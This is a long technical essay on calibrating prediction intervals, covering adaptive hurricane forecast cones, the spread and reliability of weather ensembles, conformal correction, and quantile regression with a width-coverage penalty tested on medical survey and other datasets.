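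Adding the same constant to every predicted error is probably too simple, though. At 120 hours, the smallest radius is then 2.5 times the predicted error and the largest only 1.07 times. If actual errors grow in proportion to predicted ones, and are again normal in all directions, the smallest circles would hold 99% of outcomes and the largest 59%. A predicted error of 250 nautical miles would give 73%, so average coverage would look fine even though the radii increased too little with predicted error.

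### A separate cone for each level of spread

Barletta (2024), in *A Dynamically Adapting Forecast Cone Based on Ensemble Spread*, sorts past official forecasts into three classes by the spread of an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts started from slightly different conditions. For each class (small, medium and large spread), Barletta finds the radius that contained two-thirds of the official errors. The ensemble only determines a forecast's class, and no formula converts its spread into an error, so the spread can be too small on average without making the cones too narrow. In preliminary results from the 2017 to 2023 seasons, the cones for large spread were about 80% larger than those for small spread.

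A difference that large implies that a fixed cone has very uneven coverage. The next table assumes three equally common classes, radii that differ by 80% from the first to the last, and normally distributed errors in all directions. The radii are scaled so that a fixed circle of 200 nautical miles, the Atlantic value at 120 hours, contains two-thirds of the errors across all classes.

| Spread | Radius that holds two-thirds (nautical miles) | Coverage of a fixed 200-mile circle |
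|---|---|---|
| Small | 148 | 87% |
| Medium | 199 | 67% |
| Large | 266 | 46% |

Real coverage is probably somewhat more even, because storms within a class also differ in how hard they are to forecast. That makes the errors in each class heavier-tailed than the normal distribution, so coverage changes less with the radius.

The fixed cone's average coverage also depends on the mix of storms. With the figures in the table, coverage would fall to 62% in a season when half the forecasts have large spread and a quarter fall in each of the other classes. If half had small spread instead, it would be 72%. Cones with two-thirds coverage in every class would have two-thirds coverage in both seasons.

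Later tests on whole seasons fit this. In the Atlantic in 2023, when errors were large, the adaptive cones and an elliptical version stretched in the direction of greatest spread both did better than the fixed cone. Their advantage was smaller in 2024, when errors were lower. On random samples of forecasts from 2018 to 2024, the share of storms inside the cone was closer to two-thirds for both adaptive versions than for the fixed one. This supports the adaptive cones, but only on average over all storms.

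Results in the eastern Pacific were mixed, although the adaptive cones also did better there in the random samples. Errors differed less between the classes in that basin, so there was less to gain from separating them. Separation also makes each radius noisier, because each is estimated from about a third of the data. Where the classes barely differ, that noise could cancel the benefit.

Small spread was most common for strong storms in the tropical Atlantic, and large spread was most common for weak storms north of 35 degrees. This is consistent with Goerss's finding that strength and latitude help predict the error.

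### A separate region for each forecast

Three classes are still coarse. *Predicting Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Errors Using a Probabilistic Neural Network* (Fernandez, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) fits a separate region to each forecast. A small neural network predicts a two-dimensional normal distribution of the error around the official forecast. Its inputs include how far each of four models is from their average, the storm's position, strength and speed, the sea temperature, and the distance to land. Training penalises narrow distributions when the error is large and broad ones when it is small.

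The data cover more than 40,000 official forecasts from 2013 to 2023. The researchers trained separate networks for each basin and lead time, and always tested them on a year left out of the training. Successive forecasts of one storm tend to have similar errors, so splitting them between the training and test data would make the network look better than it is.

To check the widths, Fernandez and colleagues sorted the predictions at each lead time into thirds, from narrowest to widest. The median error and the range of errors both rose from each third to the next at every lead time. The fixed cone can't produce this ordering because its width at a given lead time is the same for every storm. The result shows that wider predictions tend to have larger errors, but coverage is the same in every third only if the errors also grow in proportion to the widths.

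The region meant to hold 66% of storm positions held very nearly that share at all lead times. The match was worse when the predicted distribution was divided into successive tenths, each of which should contain 10% of outcomes. The innermost and outermost tenths both contained more than 10%. The typical deviation from 10% was between 1.1 and 3.7 percentage points, compared with the 0.5 to 1 point that chance would produce if all forecasts were independent. Noisy widths, with some regions too wide and others too narrow, would cause this pattern, but so would errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution, even if every width were right.

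Hurricanes Nicole and Matthew were both in the Atlantic in early October 2016. At each lead time, the fixed cone was equally wide for both storms. The network predicted much more uncertainty for Nicole, which proved harder to forecast, and less for Matthew. Nicole's official forecasts were consistently too far northeast, and the network's predicted regions for it stretched along a northeast–southwest line. The paper presents the two storms as an illustration, so the sorted errors are better evidence that the network's uncertainty predictions work in general.

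The network beat the fixed cone for most forecasts and roughly matched a full ensemble on a score that compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome, and it used almost no computing time. Goerss's method scored about the same as the cone, so predicting part of the variation in error does not by itself make a distribution much better. The network also predicts the shape of the region, and a more accurate shape improves the score too.

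*Situational Estimation of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Uncertainty* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain from a different kind of network. Adding information from global weather models made the network's regions significantly smaller while coverage remained reliable. The added information explained variation that would otherwise have been modeled as noise.

### The case for a fixed cone

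Despite these results, the agency still gives every storm the same cone, which has some advantages. Conroy and colleagues note that a fixed area is predictable and easy to calculate. The public also knows it well. In interviews for Eastern Research Group's *Support for the Cone of Uncertainty Social and Behavioral Science Research Project* (2020), meteorologists from six countries' weather services listed familiarity among the cone's strengths. But they were all enthusiastic about a cone that changes with confidence, and they saw it as a limitation that users get the five-year cone even when the models agree.

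A stronger argument is that the cone has to be consistent with the official forecast. Fernandez and colleagues imagine an official track that reaches land in Miami while most of the ensemble passes to the north, and publishing both could cause considerable confusion. *Recommendations for improved tropical cyclone formation and position probabilistic Forecast products* (Dunion, Davis and colleagues, 2023) adds that ensemble data can arrive too late for the current forecast, that ensembles can change abruptly from one run to the next, and that some have too little spread, which would make a cone based on them too narrow.

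Most of these objections apply to drawing the cone directly from an ensemble. Barletta's cones and the network's regions keep the official track and base their size on the errors of official forecasts, so neither would contradict the official forecast. They could still change size abruptly from one forecast to the next, and they need to be maintained. For example, the hurricane model that supplied some of the network's inputs is being replaced, so the network will need different inputs and enough of the new model's forecasts to train on.

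Other agencies have accepted these drawbacks. The Japanese centre in Tokyo has set the size of its 70% circles from ensemble spread alone since 2019, and the centre on La Réunion also uses an ensemble. Dunion and colleagues also note that people who correctly read the American cone as a measure of uncertainty often believe it comes from current model runs. They would take a narrow cone as a sign of confidence in the forecast for this particular storm, although its width reflects only the forecast errors of the last five years.

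### The experimental cone of 2026

In 2026 the agency began testing a new cone alongside the old one, and Rhome (2026), in *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics*, invited comments until 30 November. The new cone replaces the circles with ellipses and aims for 90% coverage instead of two-thirds. The ellipses still come from the errors of the previous five years, but the agency now splits each error into two parts. The along-track part is how far the storm was ahead of or behind the forecast, and the cross-track part is how far it was to the left or right.

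This corrects the cone's shape. Four or five days ahead, most of the error is along the track, so a circle leaves too much room at the sides relative to the room ahead and behind. Robbie Berg of the National Hurricane Center told Henson that going to 90% therefore makes the cone longer but not much wider. The higher level also addresses a misunderstanding found in a survey Henson cites, in which nearly half of more than 2,800 Floridians thought the cone showed every path the storm could take.

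A single ellipse may have less than 90% coverage. If its half-lengths are the 90th percentiles of the along-track and cross-track errors, a storm has to be within both percentiles to be inside the ellipse, and even then it may be outside the curved edge. Coverage can't exceed 90% and will normally be lower. With independent normal errors it is 1 − exp(−1.645²/2), or 74%, and the ellipse would have to be about 30% larger in both directions to reach 90%. The whole cone has higher coverage than its ellipses because a storm that is ahead of or behind its forecast position can be outside its ellipse but still inside the cone.

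The new cone still treats easy and hard storms the same. With the three classes of spread in the earlier illustration, a fixed region that contained 90% of outcomes overall would contain 99% in the low-spread class, 93% in the middle class and 78% in the high-spread class. There would be fewer misses, but about three-quarters of them would come from the third of forecasts with the largest spread.

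The 2026 season offers only a small test of either cone. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts ten named storms in the Atlantic, one of which became a hurricane, in a year with a very strong El Niño. The agency's verification page associates El Niño years with larger errors, because more storms can end up in the westerlies. Better models reduce errors, and Local 10 News' *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model again performed best. Even if the ten storms were independent cases, an estimate of coverage would have a standard error of more than 9 percentage points if the true coverage were 90%. Data from one such season could hardly distinguish 90% coverage from 74%, let alone show whether coverage differs between easy and hard storms. The agency's error records for 2021 to 2025 would be better for checking both.

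## Weather ensembles, whose spread sets the width

An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts for the same place and time that start from slightly different estimates of the current weather, use slightly different versions of a model, or both. If 50 such forecasts, called members, range from 12 to 21 degrees for Friday's temperature, a forecaster should be less sure than if they all fall between 16 and 17. A 90% prediction interval can run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the members, so its width changes with the weather. The adaptive hurricane cones used an ensemble only to sort forecasts into classes and took their widths from past errors, but here the spread sets the width directly, so its size also has to be right.

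### What the spread contains

Ensemble members differ because forecasters don't know the atmosphere's starting state or laws exactly. Weather services estimate the starting state, called the analysis, by merging scattered observations with an earlier forecast. They then run a physical model from several altered versions of this analysis, and some also add random terms to the model's physics. AI weather models produce members in other ways. Google DeepMind's GenCast, for example, generates each member from a different sample of random noise. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) call these methods largely ad hoc in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*.

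Model error is epistemic, since a better model would reduce it. Uncertainty about the starting state can be classified either way, depending on which features the forecaster has. Suppose an eddy lies between two weather stations and neither detects it. If the features are today's observations, the eddy acts like the unrecorded feature z, and the spread it causes is aleatoric. But a weather service that could add a third station could reduce that spread, and might reasonably call it epistemic.

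No realistic observing network could remove all of this uncertainty. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow, and even errors too small for such a network to detect eventually dominate the forecast. *Xaurora* (Walt, Kofinas and colleagues, 2026) describes the atmosphere's predictability as fundamentally limited. Once the starting state no longer helps the forecast, a correct ensemble is as wide as the usual range of weather for that place and season. Better observations and models can narrow the intervals for tomorrow, but not for a date that far ahead.

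### The spread-skill ratio

Forecasters usually check the size of the spread by comparing it with the error of the ensemble mean, the average of the members. With M members, the spread-skill ratio is

√(average variance of the members) / √(average squared error of the ensemble mean − average variance of the members / M)

The subtraction corrects for the small number of members. If the members and the outcome are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ², the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is σ²(1 + 1/M), as it was for a forecast based on the average of n past observations. Subtracting σ²/M leaves σ², which makes the ratio 1. The ratio is below 1 in an underdispersed ensemble, whose members are too close together for the size of the errors, and above 1 in an overdispersed one.

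Here is the calculation for three temperature forecasts with five members each.

| Members | Mean | Variance | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 15, 16, 17, 18 | 16 | 2.5 | 18 | 4 |
| 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 | 14 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 19, 20, 20, 20, 21 | 20 | 0.5 | 21 | 1 |

The average variance is 4.33 and the average squared error 4.67. Subtracting 4.33/5 from the error leaves 3.80, so the ratio is √(4.33/3.80), or 1.07. Without the subtraction it would be 0.96, and a slightly overdispersed ensemble would look underdispersed. (Three forecasts are far too few to tell, of course. Real evaluations average over the whole globe and many starting dates.)

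A rank histogram checks the same thing without using variances. For each forecast, the analyst sorts the members and notes where the outcome falls among them. If the outcome behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places, so the histogram is flat and the range from the lowest member to the highest contains the outcome with probability (M − 1)/(M + 1). For 19 members, that is 90%. Split conformal prediction relies on the same equal-likelihood argument. Underdispersed ensembles usually produce a U shape because too many outcomes fall near or beyond the ends, overdispersed ones produce a dome, and a bias tilts the histogram.

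### Sorting forecasts by their spread

A ratio of 1 shows that spread and error agree on average, but the spread may still fail to follow the error from one forecast to the next. Suppose the spread is 1 in half of the forecasts and 3 in the other half, while the root-mean-square error is √5 (about 2.24) in both. The average variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, which equals the average squared error, so the ratio is 1. But if the errors are normal, 90% intervals based on the spread would contain 54% of outcomes in the narrow half and 97% in the wide half, for a marginal coverage of 76%.

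Comparing spread and error separately for narrow and wide forecasts exposes this. Walt and colleagues run such a test on Xaurora, an ensemble they built from Aurora, an AI weather model that issues only a single forecast. They divide the spread at each grid point by the typical spread across the globe in the same forecast, and sort the results into 14 bins. In each bin they compare the spread with the error of the ensemble mean. The spread and error should match in every bin if the spread is right everywhere. The test works like sorting intervals by width, but uses squared errors instead of coverage.

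Xaurora's original ensemble of ten members was underdispersed, most strongly at short lead times. To correct this, Walt and colleagues stretched the members' distances from the ensemble mean by factors that depended on the variable, the lead time and the size of the weather pattern. They chose the factors using forecasts for 2021 and tested them on 56 forecasts from 2022. The overall ratio rose to about 1 and the rank histograms became nearly flat. The continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for the whole predicted distribution, improved by up to 15%.

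But in the binned test, forecasts with low spread remained overconfident, with errors larger than their spread. The correction increased the spread in every bin but did not change the slope of the curve relating error to spread. It was unlikely to fix the overconfidence because it does not account for location or current weather. It adds the most spread where the members' forecasts already differ widely, and less where they are too similar, which is where the ensemble is overconfident.

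Part of the remaining slope may be due to having only ten members. Chance makes the spread of ten members wrong by about 24%, so the low-spread bins collect some cases whose spread is low by accident. These noisy widths, described earlier, would make even a perfect ensemble look somewhat overconfident in the low bins. Another possible cause is that Xaurora starts every member from the same analysis, which leaves out uncertainty about the starting state. Walt and colleagues suggest that including this uncertainty could improve calibration at short lead times.

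### When spread and error match but the forecasts are unreliable

A different failure can escape the ratio, the rank histogram and even the binned test. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, start from the idea that, in a reliable ensemble, nobody could tell the outcome apart from a member by its statistics. Over many forecasts, the members must then have the same mean and the same variance as the real weather, and two members must be as closely related to each other as a member is to the outcome. The paper derives how departures from these conditions affect the comparison of spread and error:

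average variance of the members − corrected squared error = −(bias in mean)² + (bias in variance) − 2 × (bias in covariance)

The bias in variance is the long-run variance of a member minus that of the weather. The bias in covariance is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the outcome. Spread equals error if all three biases are zero, but also whenever the terms on the right cancel.

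In one of the paper's simulations, the weather has a variance of 1 and the ensemble members have a variance of 4, so the forecasts typically depart twice as far from normal as the weather does. The covariance is 3.3 between members and 1.8 between a member and the outcome. The bias in variance is 4 − 1 = 3 and the bias in covariance is 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5, so 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0 and the biases cancel. Over 100,000 simulated forecasts with 50 members each, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was flat.

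The coverage of these forecasts is very uneven, though. With a large ensemble, the 90% interval always extends 1.38 either side of the ensemble mean, while the outcome is on average only 55% as far from normal as the ensemble mean is. The interval contains practically every outcome when the ensemble mean is within one standard deviation of normal, but only about 2% of outcomes when it is two standard deviations away. Overall coverage is still 90%, but nearly all the misses come from forecasts of unusual weather, which are often the ones people most need. Sorting the forecasts by spread doesn't reveal the problem, because all the intervals have practically the same width, so the analyst has to sort them by how far the ensemble mean is from normal.

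The same reasoning shows that "underdispersed" can be the wrong diagnosis. Dirkson and Buehner revisit a simulation in which the members again depart twice as far from normal as the weather does, but the correlation between members and the correlation between a member and the outcome are both 0.9. The members need to be closer together, even though the ratio of spread to error is 0.63 and the rank histogram is U-shaped, which would lead a forecaster following standard practice to increase the spread. Halving each member's distance from normal corrects both the ensemble mean and the spread.

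| Ensemble | Average variance | Average squared error | Spread-skill ratio | 90% half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.04 |
| Every distance from normal halved | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Random noise added to each member | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.64 |

The figures assume a large ensemble. Both corrections give a ratio of 1 and a flat histogram, but adding noise makes the intervals more than three times as wide as necessary and leaves the members' exaggerated swings in place. Most of the original error came from the centre of the intervals, and widening them compensated for it only on average. It is safer to diagnose too much spread, because in all the cases without a bias in the mean that Dirkson and Buehner examined, a spread larger than the error had to shrink.

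Dirkson and Buehner also found this cancellation in Canada's operational ensemble. Over two summer months, its five-day temperature forecasts for the southeastern United States varied too much from day to day, yet the spread looked almost perfect once the average bias was removed. The rank histogram was also roughly flat, but the ensemble gave too high a probability to temperatures in the top 5% of the local range. These results show that the problem occurs in practice, but one region in one summer is too little to show how common it is. They recommend checking the mean, the variance and the correlations separately, so that errors in one can't mask errors in another.

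### Separating the observations from the model

The total spread also doesn't show whether a forecast is uncertain because of poor observations or a poor model. Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, designed an ensemble that separates these two sources of uncertainty. They modified Aardvark Weather, an AI system that forecasts directly from raw observations. Its encoder turns the observations into a starting state, and its processor moves that state forward one day at a time. They added random noise, whose size was learned in training, to the encoder and used Monte Carlo dropout in the processor.

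Each forecast has 49 members, seven runs from each of seven noisy starting states. Runs from the same starting state differ only because of the processor, so their variance measures the model's contribution. The variance of the seven group averages measures the observations' contribution, once the researchers subtract the model noise left in each average. The two contributions add up to the total variance.

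They tested the ensemble on 337 starting dates in 2018 and six variables, including temperature, wind and pressure.

| Lead time | Spread-skill ratio, average | Range across variables | Share of variance from observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (analysis) | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.68 | 100%, by design |
| 1 day | 1.03 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 13% |
| 10 days | 0.93 | not stated | 4% |

At analysis time the spread is much too small. With a ratio of 0.60, the variance would have to be nearly three times as large to match the squared error. One day later the total spread is about right, even though the uncertainty about the starting state is still too small. The processor was trained to make good forecasts from these starting states, so it could have learned to add some of the missing spread itself.

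A control experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers trained a version of the processor on noise-free starting states, the observations' share at day 1 rose from 14% to 25%, because the processor added less spread. From day 5 onwards the two versions agreed closely. Almeida and colleagues therefore treat the observations' share as a lower bound and the model's share as an upper bound. They also note that uncertainty about the starting state dominates conventional ensembles at day 1. An ensemble can thus have a good overall ratio even if its spread is wrongly divided between the two sources, and a weather service that relied on the 13% could invest too little in observations.

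The researchers also withheld observations to check whether each part of the variance responds as it should. Without data from IASI, a satellite instrument and the system's most influential source, the variance assigned to the observations rose by 66 to 84% over the first four days, while the variance assigned to the model changed by at most about 10%. This is good evidence that the encoder's noise tracks the observations. However, the total variance changed by only −3 to +4%, because the observations' share was so small. If losing IASI made the forecasts noticeably less accurate, the intervals would hardly have widened to reflect it.

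Almeida and colleagues call the uncertainty from the observations aleatoric and the uncertainty from the model epistemic. They note that these labels assume a fixed observing network. The undetected eddy's effects also count as aleatoric only under that assumption.

An ensemble with large errors can still have a ratio near 1 if its intervals are wide enough. At day 1 the system's continuous ranked probability score was 71% worse than that of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' operational ensemble.

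### Correcting the intervals with past errors

Forecasters can also leave the ensemble as it is and adjust its intervals according to how often earlier intervals missed the outcome. Asch and colleagues did this for three AI-based ensembles, GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS, using temperature and precipitation forecasts from 2022 to 2024. Their version of conformal prediction keeps adjusting as new outcomes arrive, so it doesn't need future cases to resemble past ones, as split conformal prediction does.

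In its simplest form, the method extends both ends of the ensemble's interval by the same amount, called the padding, which can be negative. For a 90% interval, each miss increases the padding by 0.9 of a small step and each hit reduces it by 0.1. One miss therefore balances nine hits, and the padding keeps drifting until misses make up 10% of outcomes. The long-run share of hits approaches 90% for any distribution with bounded outcomes, however poor the ensemble. (The study actually adjusted which percentile of the past year's errors to use as padding, so that the same step size would suit every climate.)

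The original intervals mostly contained too few outcomes. After the correction, average coverage was almost exactly on target at every nominal level tested and at lead times from 1 to 15 days. It took days to come within 1 percentage point of the target and about a month to come within 0.1 points. The continuous ranked probability score hardly changed. An older statistical correction, which fits a distribution to the ensemble's mean and spread, also improved coverage but left it further from the target. AIFS-ENS had trained on some data from the test period, so its results are not a strict test on new data.

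Coverage also became more even across regions, because each grid point has its own padding. It improved at the vast majority of grid points, with large gains for GenCast's temperatures over the Andes and India, and for NeuralGCM's precipitation over the Sahara. In parts of Antarctica, NeuralGCM's precipitation intervals still contained too many outcomes, because both ends of the interval and the outcome were often zero, and such an interval can't be narrowed.

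The guarantee for each place still applies only to the average over time, not to calm and unsettled days separately. Equal padding can make coverage less even across days. Suppose that the spread at one place is 1 on calm days and 3 on unsettled days, that the two are equally common, and that errors are normal with a standard deviation 30% larger than the spread. The original 90% intervals then contain 79% of outcomes on both kinds of day. A padding of 0.81 raises average coverage to 90%, but gives 94% on calm days and 86% on unsettled ones. Multiplying every width by 1.3 would give 90% on both.

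Asch and colleagues separately examined days when the outcome was above the 95th percentile for the place and date. All three ensembles had lower coverage on these days than overall. The correction raised coverage for temperature, though not to 90%, and made little difference for precipitation. These figures are hard to interpret because the days are grouped by outcome, and even a correct interval will miss extreme outcomes more often. For example, if a perfect forecast explained three-quarters of the variance in temperature and everything were normally distributed, its 90% intervals would contain only about 76% of outcomes above the 95th percentile. Grouping days by how extreme the forecast was would give a fairer test.

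## Quantile regression on medical spending and other data

Quantile regression uses past cases to fit each end of a prediction interval as a function of the features. For a 90% interval, one function estimates the 5% quantile, the value that 5% of outcomes with those features fall below, and the other estimates the 95% quantile. The two functions are further apart where outcomes are more scattered, so the interval's width can vary with the noise without any assumption about the shape of the noise distribution.

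### The pinball loss

Least squares estimates means. To estimate quantiles, the method minimises the pinball loss instead, which weights errors in the two directions differently. For the quantile at level τ, an estimate q and an outcome y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) otherwise

For the 95% quantile, an estimate one unit too low has a loss of 0.95, and an estimate one unit too high has a loss of 0.05. The best estimate is therefore high enough that few outcomes lie above it.

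Suppose five patients visited a doctor 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 times, and an analyst wants the 75% quantile.

| Estimate | Loss from outcomes above it | Loss from outcomes below it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 × (1 + 7) = 6 | 0.25 × (2 + 1) = 0.75 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 | 0.25 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 | 0.25 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 2.5 | 6.25 |

The best estimate is 4. If the last patient had made 100 visits, every total would rise by the same 67.5 and 4 would still be best, so one extreme outcome does not raise the estimate.

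With features, the method looks for the function with the lowest total loss over all training cases. If the model can shift each function freely up and down, about 5% of the training outcomes fall below the lower function and 5% above the upper one. Coverage on the training data is then close to 90% even if the functions estimate the quantiles poorly.

### Why fitted quantiles cover too little

The true 5% and 95% quantiles describe the noise, but the fitted quantiles are only estimates, and the interval between them includes no term like h, which allowed for estimation error in the straight-line formula. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses quantile regression for the aleatoric part only and adds a separate epistemic term that grows where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ more.

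Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out how much coverage this costs. They assume a linear relationship, normally distributed features and a model of the right form. With d features and n training cases, and d much smaller than n, a fitted upper quantile at level τ has coverage of about

τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n

whatever the distribution of the noise. With ten cases per feature, the fitted 95% quantile is above only 90.5% of new outcomes. The fitted 5% quantile is off by as much in the other direction, so an interval between the two would contain about 81% of outcomes instead of 90%.

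Coverage falls because, as with noisy widths, outward and inward errors don't cancel. Outcomes become rarer further from the centre, so moving an endpoint outwards adds less coverage than is lost by moving it inwards the same distance.

### A quiet group and a noisy group

Feldman and colleagues tested quantile regression on simulated data with 50 features. One feature divides the cases into a low-noise group (80%) and a high-noise group (20%). The mean outcome is zero for every case, so the features affect only the noise. In the simpler of two versions, the noise formula implies standard deviations of about 0.45 in the low-noise group and 3 in the high-noise group, so correct 90% intervals are about 1.5 and 10 wide.

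Nominal 90% prediction intervals from a small neural network trained on 5,040 cases covered 80% of new cases in the low-noise group and 66% in the high-noise group, averaged over 30 random divisions of the data. Coverage on the training data was much higher, and the gap grew as training continued. Stopping training when the loss on separate validation cases was lowest did not close the gap.

A gap of this kind is a sign of overfitting. The network has roughly 7,500 adjustable weights, more than the number of training cases, so it can fit the two quantile functions too closely to individual training outcomes, and that fit doesn't carry over to new outcomes. The cause is too little data for the model rather than misspecification, since such a network is also flexible enough to approximate the true quantiles. The epistemic uncertainty is large, but coverage on the training data doesn't reveal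 it because it looks fine.

The mean widths show that coverage fell short for different reasons in the two groups. In the noisy group, the intervals averaged 6.45, about a third too narrow. Well-centred intervals of that width would contain 71% of outcomes, so narrowness explains most of the shortfall. In the quiet group, the intervals averaged 1.59, slightly wider than necessary. Well-centred intervals of that width would contain about 92% of outcomes, so the intervals must have been misplaced or varied needlessly in width.

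### Penalising the correlation between width and coverage

Feldman and colleagues turned their rule that correct coverage is independent of width into a training method called orthogonal quantile regression. For each batch of training cases, the method records the width of every interval and whether it contains its outcome, then computes the correlation between the two. It multiplies the correlation's absolute value by a chosen weight and adds the result to the pinball loss, and the network is trained to reduce the sum. Because a yes-or-no measure of coverage gives no direction in which to move the interval's ends, the method replaces it with a smooth approximation. The batches are large, about 1,000 cases each, because a correlation computed from a few cases mostly reflects chance.

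| | Correct intervals (approximate) | Plain quantile regression | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet group: coverage | 90% | 80% | 87% |
| Quiet group: mean width | 1.5 | 1.59 | 1.62 |
| Noisy group: coverage | 90% | 66% | 83% |
| Noisy group: mean width | 10 | 6.45 | 9.18 |

The noisy group's intervals became much wider, as they needed to. The quiet group's coverage rose by more than 7 percentage points although its intervals hardly widened, so the penalty must have reduced the overfitting too. In the version with more noise, the quiet group's intervals became narrower while their coverage rose from 81% to 87%. But coverage stayed below 90% in both groups.

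The correlation fell from 0.105 to 0.038. A correlation with a yes-or-no variable is small even when coverage is very uneven. For example, if all intervals within a group had the same width, the original 13-point gap between the groups would give a correlation of only about −0.13.

Correlation detects only a straight-line trend. If coverage were low for the narrowest and widest intervals and high for those in between, the correlation could be zero. Feldman and colleagues therefore also use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect dependence of any shape. Braun and colleagues describe HSIC as the distance between the joint distribution of width and coverage and the distribution they would have if they were independent. HSIC can replace the correlation in the penalty, but on six of nine real datasets, training on the correlation also gave a better HSIC than training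 on HSIC itself. Feldman and colleagues suggest that this may be because their correlation runs used larger batches and better-tuned penalty strengths.

They also prove that, with unlimited data, the true quantiles remain the best solution under the penalty if the network can represent them, because they minimise the pinball loss and have zero correlation. But the proof doesn't explain the improvement on 5,040 cases. The penalty uses coverage on the training data, where overfitting makes coverage look better than it is.

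### The medical survey

Three of the nine real datasets come from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which follows panels of American households. The outcome in these datasets is the amount of care used rather than spending. Wieczorek (2023) describes it in *Design-based conformal prediction* as a sum of five counts, and Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) note in *With Malice Towards None* that it is strongly skewed. Each panel has 15,656 to 17,541 people and 139 features.

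Feldman and colleagues trained on 54% of each panel and tested on 40%. For the most recent panel, they sorted the test intervals from all 30 trials into 100 groups by length and plotted the coverage of each group. The curve was closer to 90% with the penalty than without it. They also searched the feature space for the slab with the lowest coverage. A slab is a region where some weighted sum of the features lies between two limits. The worst-region gap is the difference between coverage in that slab and overall coverage.

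The next table shows averages over the three panels, with widths in standard deviations of the outcome. Its last two rows include a conformal correction, which moves both ends of every interval by the same distance so that 90% of held-out outcomes fall inside.

| Method | Coverage | Mean width | Correlation of width and coverage | Worst-region gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82.6% | 0.85 | 0.056 | 8.2 points |
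| With penalty | 84.5% | 1.01 | 0.027 | 5.8 points |
| Plain, corrected | 90.0% | 0.94 | 0.115 | 10.6 points |
| With penalty, corrected | 90.0% | 1.06 | 0.063 | 5.6 points |

The corrected rows are the fairest comparison because they have the same average coverage. The penalty made the intervals 13% wider and roughly halved the worst-region gap, which is a reasonable trade-off if coverage for particular kinds of patient matters.

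The correction raised average coverage to 90% but doubled the correlation, with or without the penalty. The narrow intervals probably gained most of the added coverage, as happens when calm and unsettled days get equal padding.

Overfitting probably also caused the low coverage on the survey data before correction. Bai and colleagues fitted a single 90% quantile to the same panels with models of different sizes. A linear model had 90% coverage, networks with 64 units per layer had 84 to 87%, and networks with 512 units had 73 to 81%. They then shrank one panel's training set until the linear model's coverage fell short too. The shortfall was about the same when they replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones that followed a straight line exactly, so a wrong model form can't explain it.

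The survey is an awkward test of the rule, which assumes a continuous outcome. If a healthy person has a 95% chance of using no care, an interval that contains only zero already has 95% coverage and can't get narrower. Correct intervals for people like this would be narrow and cover the outcome more often than intended, so some correlation between width and coverage would remain. A penalty could remove that correlation only by making other intervals wrong.

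*Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) groups people by race instead of by interval width, and reports coverage for a newer method on the same three panels. At a nominal 90%, coverage was about 88% for white people and 90 to 91% for everyone else, although the intervals for white people were about 12% wider. The paper attributes the greater difficulty of predicting for white people to their smaller number in the data. When particular groups matter, Feldman and colleagues recommend setting the correction separately for each group, as Romano and colleagues do, because their own penalty does not guarantee coverage within any group.

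Wieczorek points out that papers using the panels appear to treat the respondents as a simple random sample, ignoring how the survey selected them. These figures therefore don't describe coverage for Americans in general.

### Flat coverage with the wrong widths

The benefits are less consistent on the other six datasets. The table gives each result first for plain quantile regression and then for the version with the penalty, both without the conformal correction.

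| Dataset | Coverage | Mean width | Worst-region gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook comments, first version | 88.1% → 90.5% | 1.09 → 1.44 | 6.4 → 4.2 |
| Facebook comments, second version | 87.4% → 91.1% | 1.07 → 1.41 | 6.8 → 4.5 |
| Blog comments | 82.9% → 88.9% | 1.36 → 1.64 | 10.0 → 7.9 |
| Protein structure | 88.4% → 89.1% | 1.88 → 2.03 | 1.2 → 1.8 |
| Robot arm | 84.6% → 88.6% | 0.98 → 1.28 | 1.6 → 1.4 |
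| Naval propulsion | 89.9% → 89.5% | 0.56 → 1.49 | 2.8 → 4.4 |

The correlation fell on all six data sets, but on the naval data the intervals became 2.7 times as wide with no gain in coverage, and the worst-region gap grew. This naval result came from the weaker of the two penalty strengths that Feldman and colleagues tried. If the penalty had only widened each interval around the same centre, coverage would have risen far above 90%, so the network must have placed many intervals less accurately, or widened those already wide enough while narrowing others. With the conformal correction, the naval intervals were still 2.7 times as wide, and the worst-region gap also grew on the robot arm data, from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

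A network can satisfy a penalty on correlation without finding the right widths. In the earlier population, half the cases are easy, with a standard deviation of 1, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 3, so the correct half-widths are 1.64 and 4.93. A network might separate the two kinds imperfectly, giving narrow intervals to a group that is three-quarters easy and wide ones to an equally large group that is three-quarters hard.

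| Half-width | Coverage, easy cases | Coverage, hard cases | Coverage, all cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.66 | 99% | 62% | 90% |
| 4.50 | almost 100% | 87% | 90% |

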